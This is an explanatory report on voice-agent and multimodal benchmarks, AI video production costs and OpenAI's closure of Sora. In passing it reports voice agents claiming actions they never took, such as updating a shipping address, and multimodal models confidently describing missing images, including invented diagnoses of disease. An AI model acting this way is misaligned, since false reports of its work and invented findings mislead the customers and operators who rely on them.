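τ-Voice tests whether a voice agent can finish a customer-service task while managing the conversation. A language model plays the caller and another program gives it a voice. The two sides exchange audio in slices of 200 milliseconds, so either can interrupt. The agent can look up and change records, such as an order or a flight booking. It passes if the database ends in the correct state and it has told the caller what it should.

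Ray and colleagues compared three voice models with text models on the same 278 tasks. In the clean condition, callers had American accents and there was no noise or interruption. The realistic condition used varied accents and added background noise, lost audio and interruptions. For each voice result, the table gives the clean score first, then the realistic one.

| Tasks | GPT-5, text | GPT-4.1, text | OpenAI, voice | Google, voice | xAI, voice |
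|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 81% | 76% | 71% / 45% | 45% / 30% | 48% / 39% |
| Airline | 83% | 53% | 48% / 40% | 28% / 30% | 46% / 36% |
| Telecom | 90% | 34% | 28% / 21% | 20% / 18% | 58% / 40% |
| Average | 85% | 54% | 49% / 35% | 31% / 26% | 51% / 38% |

The paper's main finding is that voice agents in realistic conditions keep only 30–45% of the text score of GPT-5, which reasons at length before it replies. GPT-4.1 doesn't, so it is a closer match for the voice models. It beats the best of them by only 3 points in clean conditions and 16 in realistic ones. GPT-5 beats the best realistic voice score by 47 points, but it also beats GPT-4.1 by 31, so much of the gap comes from weaker reasoning rather than speech itself. Isolating the effect of speech would require testing the same language model in both text and speech.

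Accents lowered xAI's and OpenAI's scores more than noise did when Ray and colleagues added each separately to the retail tasks. With accents, xAI's score fell from 48% to 30% and OpenAI's from 71% to 60%, but Google's only from 45% to 44%. Noise lowered each model's score by 2 to 4 points, which could be chance on 114 tasks. The accents were synthetic, so the size of their effect on real callers is uncertain.

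Many failures began when the agent tried to confirm the caller's identity. It misheard a name or email address, even when the caller spelled it out, and could not proceed without it. In other failures, the agent heard correctly but reasoned badly or claimed to have done something it hadn't, as when one agent said it had updated a shipping address.

Scores have risen sharply since then. Artificial Analysis now uses version 2.0 of the benchmark, which has 50 tasks in each of the three areas and whose scores can't be compared with those from the first version. GPT-Realtime-1.5, the OpenAI model that Ray and colleagues tested, scores 38.8% on version 2.0. In early December 2026, Phonic 1.1 led with 82.8%, followed by its predecessor with 79.9%, Gemini 4 Live with 75.0% and GPT-Live-1 with 74.5%.

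GPT-Live-1's result depends heavily on the text model it passes its reasoning to. It scores 74.5% with GPT-6 Astra at medium effort and 59.3% with the Sol model at low effort. GPT-Live-1 also gets extra instructions and a slightly different simulated caller, so its rank against other companies' models is less certain than the scores suggest.

It is unclear whether noise and accents still cause as much trouble. The new version uses only two caller voices, while the original used seven. The leaderboard also ranks only voice models, so it doesn't show how far they still trail text models on the same tasks.

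### What callers prefer

People who talk to the models do not always prefer the ones with the best test scores. In Artificial Analysis' Speech Agent Arena, a participant attempts the same task, such as booking a dental check-up, with two unnamed systems and then chooses between them. In early December, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at its minimal setting was the highest-rated speech-to-speech model, with 1,078 points, although it scores only 72.3% on turn-taking and 26.2% on τ-Voice 2.0. Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus scores 98.4% and 54.6% on the same measures but had 844 points. By the Elo formula, participants would prefer the Gemini model about 79% of the time, even though it completed fewer of the arena's tasks (74.1% against 87.4%).

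The sound of the voice or the style of the replies may explain this, and neither affects the automatic tests much. τ-Voice's simulated caller reads a transcript of the agent's words, so an unpleasant voice or a badly timed laugh can't lower the score. *DuplexWorld* (2026) cites a similar finding from the EVA-Bench benchmark, where no system was good at both completing tasks accurately and holding a pleasant conversation.

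There is less evidence on long conversations and on languages other than English. *M3-DuplexBench* (2026) tested models over several turns in English and Japanese and found that they behaved differently in the two languages. A delay that suits a Danish speaker might seem hesitant to a Japanese one, so a single target delay would not suit all languages. *An LLM Is All You Need* describes InteractionBench, which tests other neglected skills, such as controlling volume, whispering, and remembering facts after more than twenty turns.

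Neither the arena nor τ-Voice includes human agents for comparison, so it is unclear whether an 82.8% success rate is better or worse than a trained employee would achieve with the same rules and the same noisy phone line. Adding human agents to the arena without telling callers would provide that comparison and show whether callers prefer them to AI.

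## How well do models understand images, video and sound together?

A multimodal model may have to answer questions about a photograph, a diagram or an hour of video with a soundtrack, while a voice agent on a phone line interprets only sound. The multimodal model usually answers in words, unlike the video models that solved mazes by generating a video of the solution. The best models now match experts on college-level questions about images, but in March 2026 the best one could read only about half the clocks in a test that people find easy.

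### How pictures and sound become tokens

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, each represented by a list of numbers. A typical multimodal model divides an image into small patches, and a network called an encoder turns the patches into lists of numbers of the same kind. The model can then relate the words "red car" in a question to the part of the image that shows one, much as it relates two words in a sentence.

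Video uses a large number of tokens. Google's developer guide *Video understanding* says that Gemini models, by default, receive one frame from each second of video, as 66 tokens at low resolution or 258 at high resolution. Each second of sound adds 32 tokens. With timestamps and other data, the total is roughly 100 or 300 tokens a second, so a model that accepts a million tokens can process about three hours of video at low resolution or one hour at high resolution. At 24 frames a second and high resolution, a million tokens would cover less than three minutes.

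A model that receives one frame per second of video misses most of the frames. An event visible for a fifth of a second has a 20% chance of appearing in a sampled frame. A pendulum that swings back and forth exactly once a second would be in the same position in every sampled frame, so the model would have almost no visual evidence that it moved. The sound has finer timing, so a model may detect a bang even if the flash fell between two sampled frames. Developers can raise the frame rate, but they pay for the extra tokens.

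Since September 2026, some Gemini models have had a mode in which they search a video's frames, sound or transcript for relevant moments and examine those at a higher frame rate if necessary (Doshi and Lučić, *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini*, 2026). PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens by up to 88%* (2026) reports that on one long-video test, this cut the tokens per question from 397,600 to 47,700 and raised accuracy slightly, from 87.5% to 88.5%. The method needs some clue about where to look, and Google still recommends fixed sampling when a user needs frame-level precision across a whole clip.

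### MMMU and its harder successor

*MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark of about 11,500 college-level problems in 30 subjects, each combining text with images such as diagrams, charts or tables. When the benchmark was released, the best model was GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepted images, which scored about 56%. By February 2026, 27 months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had reached 88.2%, according to Stanford HAI, compared with 88.6% for the best human expert.

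The remaining gap of 0.4 points is too small to mean much, since even on a test of 1,000 questions, a score near 88% has a margin of error of about 2 points either way. The 88.6% is also the best human result, so a typical expert would score lower.

By then MMMU was close to saturation, with the top four models within about 1.5 points of one another. A perfect score may be impossible, because any large benchmark is likely to have some wrong official answers. If 5% of them were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 95%.

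MMMU-Pro is a harder version of the MMMU test. It leaves out questions that text-only models could answer and offers up to ten answer choices instead of four, which lowers the expected score for random guessing from 25% to about 10%. It also includes a version that puts the question inside the image, so the model has to read it there.

MMMU-Pro is now approaching saturation too. *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, November 2025) reported 81% for Gemini 3 Pro, up from 68% for its predecessor. A year later, Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* listed GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon at 89% and Gemini 4 Argon at 88%. Artificial Analysis has also adopted tests closer to professional work. In one from Google DeepMind, a model reads files such as engineering schematics or clinical scans and must produce the document a professional would.

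### Learning from a lecture

*Video-MMMU* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark of educational videos, has questions about details, the main idea and new cases. In one example, a video calculates how long a trajectory takes at an angle of 25 degrees, and the question about the main idea changes the angle to 30 degrees. For a video about disorders of the pelvis, the new case is another patient's X-ray.

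The "human experts" who set the 74.4% baseline were senior undergraduates. They could use course materials and notes but not search the internet. Each student tried the new-case question before and after watching the video. The benchmark uses the improvement to measure "knowledge gain". The table compares the students with the two best models in the original test.

| | Details | Main idea | New case | Overall | Knowledge gain |
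|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 84.3% | 78.7% | 60.3% | 74.4% | 33.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.0% | 69.7% | 55.7% | 65.8% | 11.4% |
| GPT-4o | 66.0% | 62.0% | 55.7% | 61.2% | 15.6% |

The models scored less than 5 points below the students on questions about new cases, supposedly the hardest, but 12 to 18 points below them on questions about details. The models probably knew much of the subject already and missed much of the video. Claude received 20 frames from each video, or about one every 25 seconds, and GPT-4o received 50. Some questions about details depend on what the lecturer says, but the models had no transcript in the main test. When Hu and colleagues added transcripts for Claude and an open model, scores rose for details and main ideas but fell for new cases.

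A model can score well overall without learning anything from the videos. For most subjects, the new-case questions come from MMMU and MMMU-Pro, and a model that could already answer them would have a knowledge gain near zero. The gain is negative if a model answers fewer questions correctly after watching the video than before. Stanford HAI reports negative gains for about a third of the models.

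### Have models passed the students?

Stanford HAI's 2026 report stated that, as of 2025, no model had reached the 74.4% baseline. The best score it listed was 66.0%, by a small model, Keye-VL-1.5-8B. Both claims were accurate for the benchmark's public leaderboard but not for the field, because the leaderboard's newest entries from the leading companies were 2024 models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

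Google announced in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had scored 87.6%, 13 points above the students. VentureBeat's *Google unveils Gemini 3 claiming the lead in math, science* listed the previous model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 83.6%. A comparison table from Alibaba Cloud lists six models with scores from 80.0% to 87.6%. So models had passed the students' score by November 2025 at the latest, months before the report came out. Stanford HAI's ranking for MVBench, another video test, also omits models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

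Developers may have given their models more frames than Hu and colleagues did, or the soundtrack, so part of the rise in scores since 2024 could come from the test conditions. Extra frames or sound wouldn't make the comparison with people unfair, because the students could watch the whole video. The larger uncertainty is how much Gemini 3 Pro learned from watching, since Google's headline figure measures only overall accuracy.

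### Answering without looking

Models can answer many questions about images correctly without seeing the images. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models of late 2025 on six benchmarks, including MMMU-Pro and Video-MMMU, with the images and videos left out. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their normal scores. The share ranged from 60% to 99% depending on the benchmark and was highest on medical benchmarks.

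Suppose a model gets 88% with the images and 66% without them, and so keeps 75% of its score. At most 34% of the questions then required the image. If adding the images never made a right answer wrong, the model got 22 of those 34 points, or about 65%. That is much less impressive than 88%, though the model may still have used the images on questions it could answer without them.

The models also rarely pointed out that an image was missing. Asadi and colleagues wrote questions about nonexistent images in 20 categories, and the models they tested confidently described details of those images more than 60% of the time on average. The researchers call such a description a mirage. When asked to make diagnoses from missing medical images, Gemini 3 Pro tended to report disease, including heart attacks and melanoma. A user whose image failed to upload might therefore receive a frightening diagnosis.

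The wording of a benchmark question can unintentionally hint at the answer. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the public questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On separate test questions, it beat every leading multimodal model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The questions evidently contained patterns that pointed to the right answers but that a person reading them one at a time would be unlikely to notice.

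*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) argues that ordinary training does little to stop models from ignoring the image. Training rewards correct answers, and when the question alone is usually enough to predict the answer, a model that ignores the image does almost as well as one that uses it. The paper tested five models on ten kinds of material, and at least one of them answered correctly without the image on 46% of the questions. The share for any single model would be lower. Adding the image improved accuracy by 1 point on one kind of material and by 77 points on another, so the problem is severe in some fields and minor in others.

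The simplest control is to run every test twice, with and without the images, and publish both scores. Another is to remove the questions that models can answer without the images, as MMMU-Pro did. But this filtering can miss many such questions, because researchers usually tell the model that there is no image and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that models did markedly worse under that instruction than when they were left to assume that an image was present.

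Arena's Vision ranking provides a partial check, because human voters compare two models' answers about an image they can see and may notice an invented detail. Gemini 3 Pro led in early 2026 with about 1,285 points, and Alibaba (2026) reported second place for its Qwen3.8-Max in August. Voters can still prefer a well-written wrong answer, particularly if the image is a medical scan they can't interpret.

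### Telling the time

Questions about clocks are harder to answer without seeing the image, because "What time is it?" contains no clue and a clock face can show 720 different times to the nearest minute. ClockBench has 180 clock designs and asks four questions about each. According to ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, the model first reads the clock or reports that it shows an impossible time. The other questions require it to add or subtract time, turn a hand by a given angle, or convert to another time zone. The full set is private, which keeps it out of training data.

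When ClockBench came out in 2025, the best model read 13.3% of the clocks correctly, compared with 89.1% for people, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. By March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.4, read 50.6% correctly, but scores varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6 read only 8.9%, even though it was within 5 points of the leader on MMMU's expert questions.

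When people misread a clock, their median error was three minutes, whereas the models' median errors ranged from about one to three hours. Confusing the two hands can produce an error of several hours. At 3:40, for example, the hour hand is 110 degrees clockwise from the top and the minute hand is at 240 degrees, so swapping them gives a reading of about 8:18.

In *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, Fu, González and colleagues (2025) suggested that the training data probably contained too few clocks showing different times. Stanford HAI reports that when Fu's team trained on 5,000 synthetic clock images, results improved on familiar styles, but not on real photographs or on clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands. Models that mixed up the hands also became worse at judging their directions, which suggests trouble with combining several visual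 cues.

Clock reading may have improved a good deal since March. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026), a November paper on generating pictures of clocks, uses GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 to check whether the clocks are readable. The researchers presumably thought those models read clocks fairly well, although the paper also uses a specialized clock-reading program. This is weak evidence compared with a new ClockBench score.

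Models do well on some basic perception tasks. The six models in Alibaba Cloud's table scored between 90.6% and 97.3% on CountBench, which tests counting objects in a picture. Scores were lower on ERQA, which tests how well models understand physical scenes in the way a robot needs to. The five models with ERQA scores got between 46.8% and 70.5%.

### Long videos and soundtracks

The videos in Video-MME, a widely used test, average 17 minutes. In Alibaba Cloud's table, the six models scored between 79.0% and 87.7% on it without subtitles. Interpreting such scores requires knowing how many frames of each video the models received. Google's *Advancing the frontier of video understanding with Gemini 2.5* reports 2025 tests that limited most videos to 256 frames, or about one frame every four seconds for a 17-minute video. Google allowed 7,200 frames in its test on hour-long videos.

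A two-hour film sampled once a second has 7,200 frames, or about 720,000 tokens at low resolution with sound, so it fits within a million-token limit. That doesn't guarantee that a model can follow the plot, which requires connecting events that may be an hour apart. Whether models can follow a film is the subject of a public bet discussed later. Research on long texts, cited by Stanford HAI, found that models handled simple lookups well but struggled to find several matching pieces of information. A long-video test made up mostly of questions about single moments would not reveal that weakness.

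Video-MME also gives a rough idea of how much the spoken words help. With subtitles, five of the six models scored higher, by 0.2 to 4.8 points, and one scored 3.8 points lower. Most of the questions can evidently be answered without the dialogue. Subtitles leave out tone of voice, music and off-screen noises, so the comparison doesn't measure how well a model understands sound.

To test whether a model combines sound and picture, researchers need questions that can't be answered from either one alone, such as which of two people on screen is singing out of tune. They can check the questions by running the test with only the picture, only the sound, and both. A model that scored 60% with the picture, 55% with the sound and 62% with both (invented figures) would gain very little from the combination, even though 62% might be the highest score on a leaderboard.

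## What work can people now do with these models, and what limits it?

Netflix announced in July 2026 that its creative partners had used generative AI on about 300 titles so far that year. *從概念發想到後期製作，Netflix 揭 300 部作品採生成式 AI* (TechNews, 2026) reports that the uses ranged from early concepts to post-production (the work that follows filming) and delivery. *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary* (Gerut, 2026) reports that most of these uses were in post-production. A title counts towards the 300 whether AI supplied one background or half the picture, so the number roughly indicates how common the tools are but not how much of each title they produce.

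One of the uses TechNews lists is previsualization, in which a crew makes a rough version of a scene to plan the filming. Generated video suits this well because audiences never see the result, so small mistakes don't matter. A director planning a car chase can still see where the cars and the camera will go if a door handle vanishes halfway through. A visual effects shot has to match the filmed shots on either side of it in costume, light and camera angle, so generating one became practical only as models got better at consistency and at following reference images.

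The best-known early example is the collapse of a Buenos Aires building in the Argentinian science fiction series *El Eternauta*. TVBEurope reports that Netflix's co-CEO, Ted Sarandos, said AI tools let the team finish the sequence ten times faster than they could have with conventional effects. The crew presumably didn't make the sequence both ways, so the time for conventional effects must be an estimate.

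In 2026, Sarandos gave a more modest figure for a larger job. *The American Experiment*, a five-episode documentary, contains 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage, which he said Netflix produced "twice as fast and at half the cost". Assuming the episodes average 50 minutes, that footage is about 7% of the running time. If every minute cost the same, halving the cost of that footage would cut the whole budget by only 3% or 4%. The saving could be larger, because historical scenes usually cost more than interviews. Netflix expects to put such savings into more programs, and its spending on content was due to rise by about 10% in 2026, so the amount AI saves can't be worked out from its total budget.

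Speed and cost also affect what gets made. Sarandos said some productions would have had to scale back important shots without AI because they lacked the money or the time. In those cases, AI adds a battle scene or a crowd to the program but may not save money or time.

### An advertisement from script to final cut

In 2025, Genre.ai made a 30-second ad for the prediction market Kalshi for less than $2,000. The ad ran on 11 June during the NBA Finals. It is unusually well documented because its creator, P.J. Accetturo, published many of the prompts. NPR's *An AI video ad is making a splash* (2025) describes most of the steps in making it.

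Kalshi first sent Accetturo a list of themes, ideas and bits of dialogue. He asked Gemini or ChatGPT for more ideas, picked the best and shaped them into a simple script. Gemini then expanded the script into a detailed prompt for each shot. He asked for five prompts at a time because the quality slipped when he asked for more, according to eWeek's *First Completely AI-Generated Ad Played During NBA Finals*. He pasted the prompts into Veo 3, and when a clip was wrong, he asked Gemini to revise the prompt and tried again. He then arranged the best clips in ordinary editing software and added music.

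Software therefore wrote most of the prompts and made all of the pictures. Accetturo chose the jokes, judged several hundred clips and decided the order and timing of the shots. He said the low cost did not mean that anyone could do it.

Native audio in Veo 3, which had been out for less than a month, made this ad much easier to produce. Its characters shout their predictions for the basketball final, so with a silent model Accetturo would have had to record or generate each voice and then match it to a mouth. The script also avoided the need for consistent faces across shots, one of the things video models were weak at keeping at the time. Each shot introduces somebody new, such as a bride fleeing the police in a golf cart or a farmer relaxing in a pool full of eggs.

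### The usable-shot rate

Accetturo needed 300 to 400 generations to get 15 usable clips. The usable-shot rate, which is the share of generated clips good enough to keep in the finished work, was therefore between 3.75% and 5%. At 5%, each usable clip takes 20 attempts, and the user pays for all of them:

cost per usable second = list price per second / usable-shot rate

At Veo 3's first developer price of $0.75 a second, if 5% of the footage is usable, each usable second costs $0.75/0.05 = $15, or 20 times the list price. Three hundred eight-second clips would have cost $1,800, which fits Kalshi's figure of under $2,000. Accetturo made the ad before developers could buy Veo 3 at that price, so he probably paid another way.

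Each second of the finished ad cost about $60, or 80 times the list price. The $15 figure covers all 120 seconds of video in the fifteen eight-second clips, but the ad lasts 30 seconds, so it used an average of only two seconds from each clip.

The same ad would be far cheaper to generate in late 2026. At about $0.07 a second, 300 clips would cost $168, even if the usable-shot rate had not improved. Labor would then cost more than generation. Watching every clip once takes 40 minutes, and two eight-hour days at a hypothetical wage of $50 an hour cost $800. Further price cuts would therefore save little on a job like this. A higher usable-shot rate would reduce both generation costs and working time, because people would have fewer failed clips to watch and fewer prompts to rewrite.

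Claims about how much the Kalshi ad saved are much less reliable than the count of clips. NPR reports that the $2,000 covers only the prompting, and Kalshi declined to disclose Accetturo's fee. Estimates of what a conventional ad would cost also differ. Accetturo compared his work with spots that probably cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. eWeek cites a Kalshi employee who put a comparable commercial at seven figures, but it also gives the saving as 95%. At that rate, a $2,000 ad would replace one costing only $40,000, whereas the saving on a $1 million ad would be 99.8%.

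The evidence on how viewers responded is thin. The ad had more than 3 million views on Kalshi's X account within a week, but views don't measure how many people became customers. Debra Aho Williamson, a marketing analyst, thought the ad was getting so much attention because AI had made it. That advantage will fade if such ads become common. Williamson had to watch the ad several times to work out what it was advertising. In an August 2024 survey she helped run, 48% of Gen Z and millennial consumers felt positive about AI-generated ads.

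### Comparing productions from 2024, 2025 and 2026

In early 2024, OpenAI gave a few production teams access to the first Sora. The Toronto company Shy Kids used it to make *Air Head*, a short film about a man with a yellow balloon for a head. fxguide interviewed Patrick Cederberg, who handled the post-production, for *Actually using SORA* (2024).

| | *Air Head* (2024) | Kalshi ad (2025) | *The American Experiment* (2026) |
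|---|---|---|---|
| AI footage in the finished work | About 90 seconds | 30 seconds | 17 minutes |
| Time | 3 people, 1.5 to 2 weeks | 2 days | Half the usual time |
| Generated material | "Hundreds" of clips | 300–400 clips, 15 usable | Not reported |
| Cost | Not reported | Under $2,000 for generation | Half the usual cost |

Writers often quote a ratio of 300 to 1 for *Air Head*, but this was Cederberg's guess at how much footage the team generated for each minute it used, made after he warned that "my math is bad". It does not measure how many clips were usable. At that ratio, a 90-second film would need 7.5 hours of footage. That is 1,350 to 2,700 clips at the 10 to 20 seconds per clip he mentioned, more than the "hundreds" he also described. Five hundred clips of 15 seconds would give a ratio of about 83 to 1, close to the Kalshi ad's 80 to 1. *Air Head* is therefore poor evidence that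 usable-shot rates rose or fell between 2024 and 2025.

Working speed gives a clearer comparison. Shy Kids produced three or four seconds of finished video per person per day if all three members worked full time. Accetturo produced 15 if he worked alone, about four times as many. Part of the difference comes from the scripts, since *Air Head* had to show the same character throughout.

Sora gave Shy Kids little help with that. The team could only describe the balloon and the clothes in great detail. Some balloons came out in the wrong color, some had a face, and many had a string hanging down the character's shirt. Artists removed these faults by hand. They also sped up many clips that Sora had generated in slow motion, enlarged everything from 480p, and adjusted the color so that the shots matched. When Sora didn't tilt the camera up from the character's jeans to the balloon as asked, the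 team generated a tall picture and moved a cropped frame up it. Cederberg supplied the voice, and the music was one of the company's own songs.

Later models can do several of these jobs. Reference images can keep the balloon's appearance consistent, built-in audio generation can supply speech, and editing tools can remove a string on request. A person still has to judge whether a scene is funny or needs another line, as Cederberg did several times during the edit.

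A usable-shot rate can't be calculated from the figures for *The American Experiment* because Netflix didn't report the number of attempts. "AI-enhanced" may also cover filmed or archive material that software altered. Netflix's figures are the best evidence from 2026 on professional time and cost, but they come from an executive talking to investors and don't measure whether viewers liked the result.

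Filmmakers disagree about using AI. In October 2025, while promoting his Netflix film *Frankenstein*, Guillermo del Toro said he would "rather die" than use generative AI. Steven Soderbergh has said he will use a lot of AI in a new film, according to *AI视频生成没有「终局」* (胡, 2026), a column on the Chinese technology site DoNews. AI protections were also a central issue in the 2023 Hollywood strikes, so a studio may not be free to use an AI tool as it likes, even if the tool works.

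### Short dramas and dubbing

Short serial dramas tell a story in many episodes of a minute or two, usually watched on phones. The same characters return in every episode, so keeping their appearance consistent matters more than it does in advertisements. A producer can now give the model the same portrait as a reference for each shot.

The companies that make these dramas want cheap, dependable output more than cinematic quality, according to 胡. ByteDance has been testing a tool for comic-style dramas and offers a low-cost model, Seedance 2.0 Mini, at about 0.5 yuan a second. Suppose a series has 60 episodes of 90 seconds, or 5,400 seconds, and the producer uses every usable clip in full. At 0.5 yuan a second, generating the series costs 13,500 yuan if one clip in five is usable and 54,000 yuan if one in 20 is. Raising the usable-shot rate fourfold therefore saves as much as cutting the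 price to a quarter, and it also leaves a quarter as many clips to check.

Prices can also rise. The day after OpenAI announced Sora's closure, ByteDance's video service Jimeng ended a discount for its premium members, raising their charge for a 15-second video from 45 credits to 120. A studio that had budgeted a long series at the old rate would have needed more than twice the money.

Legal disputes can make a suitable model unavailable. RCTV's *The AI Video Landscape* (2026) rated Seedance 2.0 Pro best for consistent characters, and also reported that film studios had sent its developer, ByteDance, cease-and-desist letters over copyright. ByteDance paused the worldwide launch of its official developer interface in late February, and the model was still unavailable in the United States in early April.

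Dubbing uses more of these abilities at once. Software transcribes the original dialogue, translates it, speaks the translation in a clone of the actor's voice, and alters the actor's lip movements to match. An English line that takes two seconds may take 2.6 in German. Somebody then has to shorten the translation, speed up the voice or change the picture. A mistake in the transcript is especially serious because a film dubbed into ten languages will repeat it in all ten.

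Human translators and editors still have good reason to check the jokes, names and emotion in each line. The listening tests of voice clones described earlier are only partly relevant to dubbing, because most used short clips in the speaker's own language, while a viewer of a dubbed film hears the clone for two hours in a language the actor may not speak.

Voice cloning also needs the actor's consent. Companies have held back some features that would help with dubbing, such as speech editing in Google's first Omni model. According to RCTV, ByteDance suspended a "Face-to-Voice" feature in February 2026 after it turned out to clone people's voices from a single photo.

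### Telephone agents

Telephone agents became practical once voice models could answer within about a second and complete the task. The best score on τ-Voice 2.0 in early December 2026 was 82.8%. At that rate, 172 of every 1,000 calls would end without the right result.

Whether this is good enough depends on what happens to those 172 callers. Suppose an AI call costs €0.50 and a call with an employee costs €5 (both invented). If the agent passes every failed call to an employee, the average cost is 0.50 + 0.172 × 5 = €1.36, nearly three-quarters less than if employees took every call. But the agent can only pass on a call if it recognizes that it has failed. If it wrongly reports that it has updated a shipping address, as one agent did in τ-Voice, the company will learn of the mistake when the parcel goes to the wrong address. It may then have to pay for the parcel and a second call, and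 it could lose the customer.

A single success rate doesn't separate failures that the agent detects from failures that it reports as successes. For a call center, an agent that completes 75% of tasks and hands over the rest could be cheaper than one that completes 83% and wrongly reports success on the others.

### Videos assembled by general agents

In the second half of 2026, people began making finished videos with general-purpose AI agents, which don't generate frames as video models do. From a description, Claude Opus 5.5 can write code that draws and animates a video, find material, add a voice-over and put the parts together. GPT-6 Astra can operate 3D programs such as Blender and Unreal Engine. 胡 describes one user who made a start-up's promotional video this way for $2, which presumably excludes the user's own time.

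In another example from the column, the creator Nate Herk gave GPT-6 Astra one open-ended instruction, to make a YouTube video about its own release. The agent researched the subject and wrote a script. It used other tools to produce a narration in a cloned voice and an on-screen AI presenter, then edited the footage and added music and sound effects. The result was ready to publish. This is a single demonstration, and unlike for the Kalshi ad, no count of failed attempts is available.

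Revisions take much less work with this method because the agent keeps the code that produced the video. If a client wants a bar in an animated chart to show 14% instead of 12%, the agent changes one number in the code and renders the video again. The bar grows, and everything else stays the same. With a video model, the user would have to regenerate or edit the clip, and either could change the presenter's face or misspell a label. If only 5% of shots are usable, one small correction could take 20 attempts. Video models that can edit part of a clip reduce this problem, but someone still has to check what else has changed.

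Making videos with code suits work that goes through many rounds of small changes, such as explainers, motion graphics and product videos whose text, colors and figures have to be exact. A public collection on the code-sharing site GitHub already lists more than 400 videos made with Opus 5.5. But code is a poor way to produce a convincing close-up of somebody crying. An agent can use a video model for such shots, though this brings back the problem of choosing among several attempts.

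Companies that make video models have responded by adding their own agents. In MiniMax's workspace, a main agent divides up a job and several others carry it from script to finished video. ByteDance has launched a similar assistant for its editing software. According to the column, these tools will be harder to replace than a model, because a studio that uses one for scripts, shot lists and files would have to change its whole way of working to stop using it.

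### Benchmarks built from paid work

Two benchmarks test whether AI can produce work that somebody would pay for. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, covers 44 occupations, including film and video editors, audio and video technicians, and producers and directors. Professionals compare a model's work with an experienced person's without knowing which is which. In the Remote Labor Index, released a month later by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, agents attempt 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animation, video and audio jobs. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result.

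The first results on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index were far apart. On GDPval, the best model's work matched or beat the professional's in just under half of the comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to an acceptable standard. Both figures include work outside media. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects were longer and often required several kinds of file, so an agent could do one part well and still fail the whole project.

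These scores are more than a year old and predate both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so they are a baseline and not a guide to what agents can do in December 2026. They are still useful for judging forecasts about media jobs, because they show that by late 2025 AI nearly matched professionals on well-specified tasks but was far from able to take over entire freelance projects.

### Why OpenAI closed Sora

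OpenAI announced with little public warning on 24 March 2026 that it would discontinue Sora, about six months after launching the app. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave closing dates of 26 April for the app and website and 24 September for the developer interface. The day before the announcement, OpenAI had published advice on using Sora safely, according to a Verge article quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

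The closure also ended a partnership with Disney. Sora would have offered more than 200 Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars characters, and Disney+ would have streamed a selection of users' videos, according to Scientific American's *AI Video Streaming Is Coming. Will It Be Watchable?*. Disney had also agreed to take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026).

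OpenAI said it was shutting down the Sora app because it needed to focus and demand for computing power was growing. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026), the company said the Sora team would continue its research on simulating the world to advance robotics. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) noted that all the leading AI companies were short of processing power.

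The Wall Street Journal, as summarized by The Decoder, reported that Sora cost about $1 million a day while its users fell from about a million to 500,000. If the daily cost stayed the same, OpenAI was spending about $2 a day, or $60 a month, on each remaining user. According to the Journal, the company also worried about copyright and about low-quality videos damaging its brand. Under pressure from Anthropic, it moved its computing power to coding, business products and agents.

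Estimates of Sora's cost vary widely. RCTV puts it at $15 million a day at the peak and total in-app revenue at $2.1 million. If that revenue figure is right, it would have covered about two days of costs even at the Journal's lower estimate.

Sora's quality explains less. Industry sources told The Verge that it lagged behind its competitors, but Artificial Analysis' spring ratings imply that viewers would still have chosen its clip over Seedance 2.0's about a third of the time. The Journal's account suggests that Sora's bigger problem was that OpenAI's other products could earn more from the same chips.

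Kling, a video model from the Chinese company Kuaishou, has paying customers but still loses money. 胡 reports that its revenue exceeded 650 million yuan in the first quarter of 2026, more than four times as much as a year earlier, and that it had nearly 50,000 business customers by June. But it had lost more than 2 billion yuan since the start of 2025, and it did not expect a quarter without a loss until the end of 2028. Unlike Sora, it had investors willing to wait for a profit, and it raised nearly $3 billion.

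Sora may return as a professional tool. In September, The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head* reported that Katzenberg, a Hollywood producer, had founded a start-up with Bill Peebles, Sora's former head. The company planned to train its own video models for filmmakers. In October it was in talks with OpenAI to take over Sora and adapt it, according to 杨's *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (2026). 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026) added that OpenAI would receive shares in the start-up, but neither side had commented publicly.

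The two sides had not agreed on whether the start-up would get Sora's weights (its trained parameters). With full access to them, it could retrain the model to follow camera directions and keep characters the same from shot to shot. In 2024, Cederberg had called control the most desirable and most elusive feature of such tools. At that time, a request for a camera pan worked about six times in ten.

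## How accurate were AI researchers' survey forecasts?

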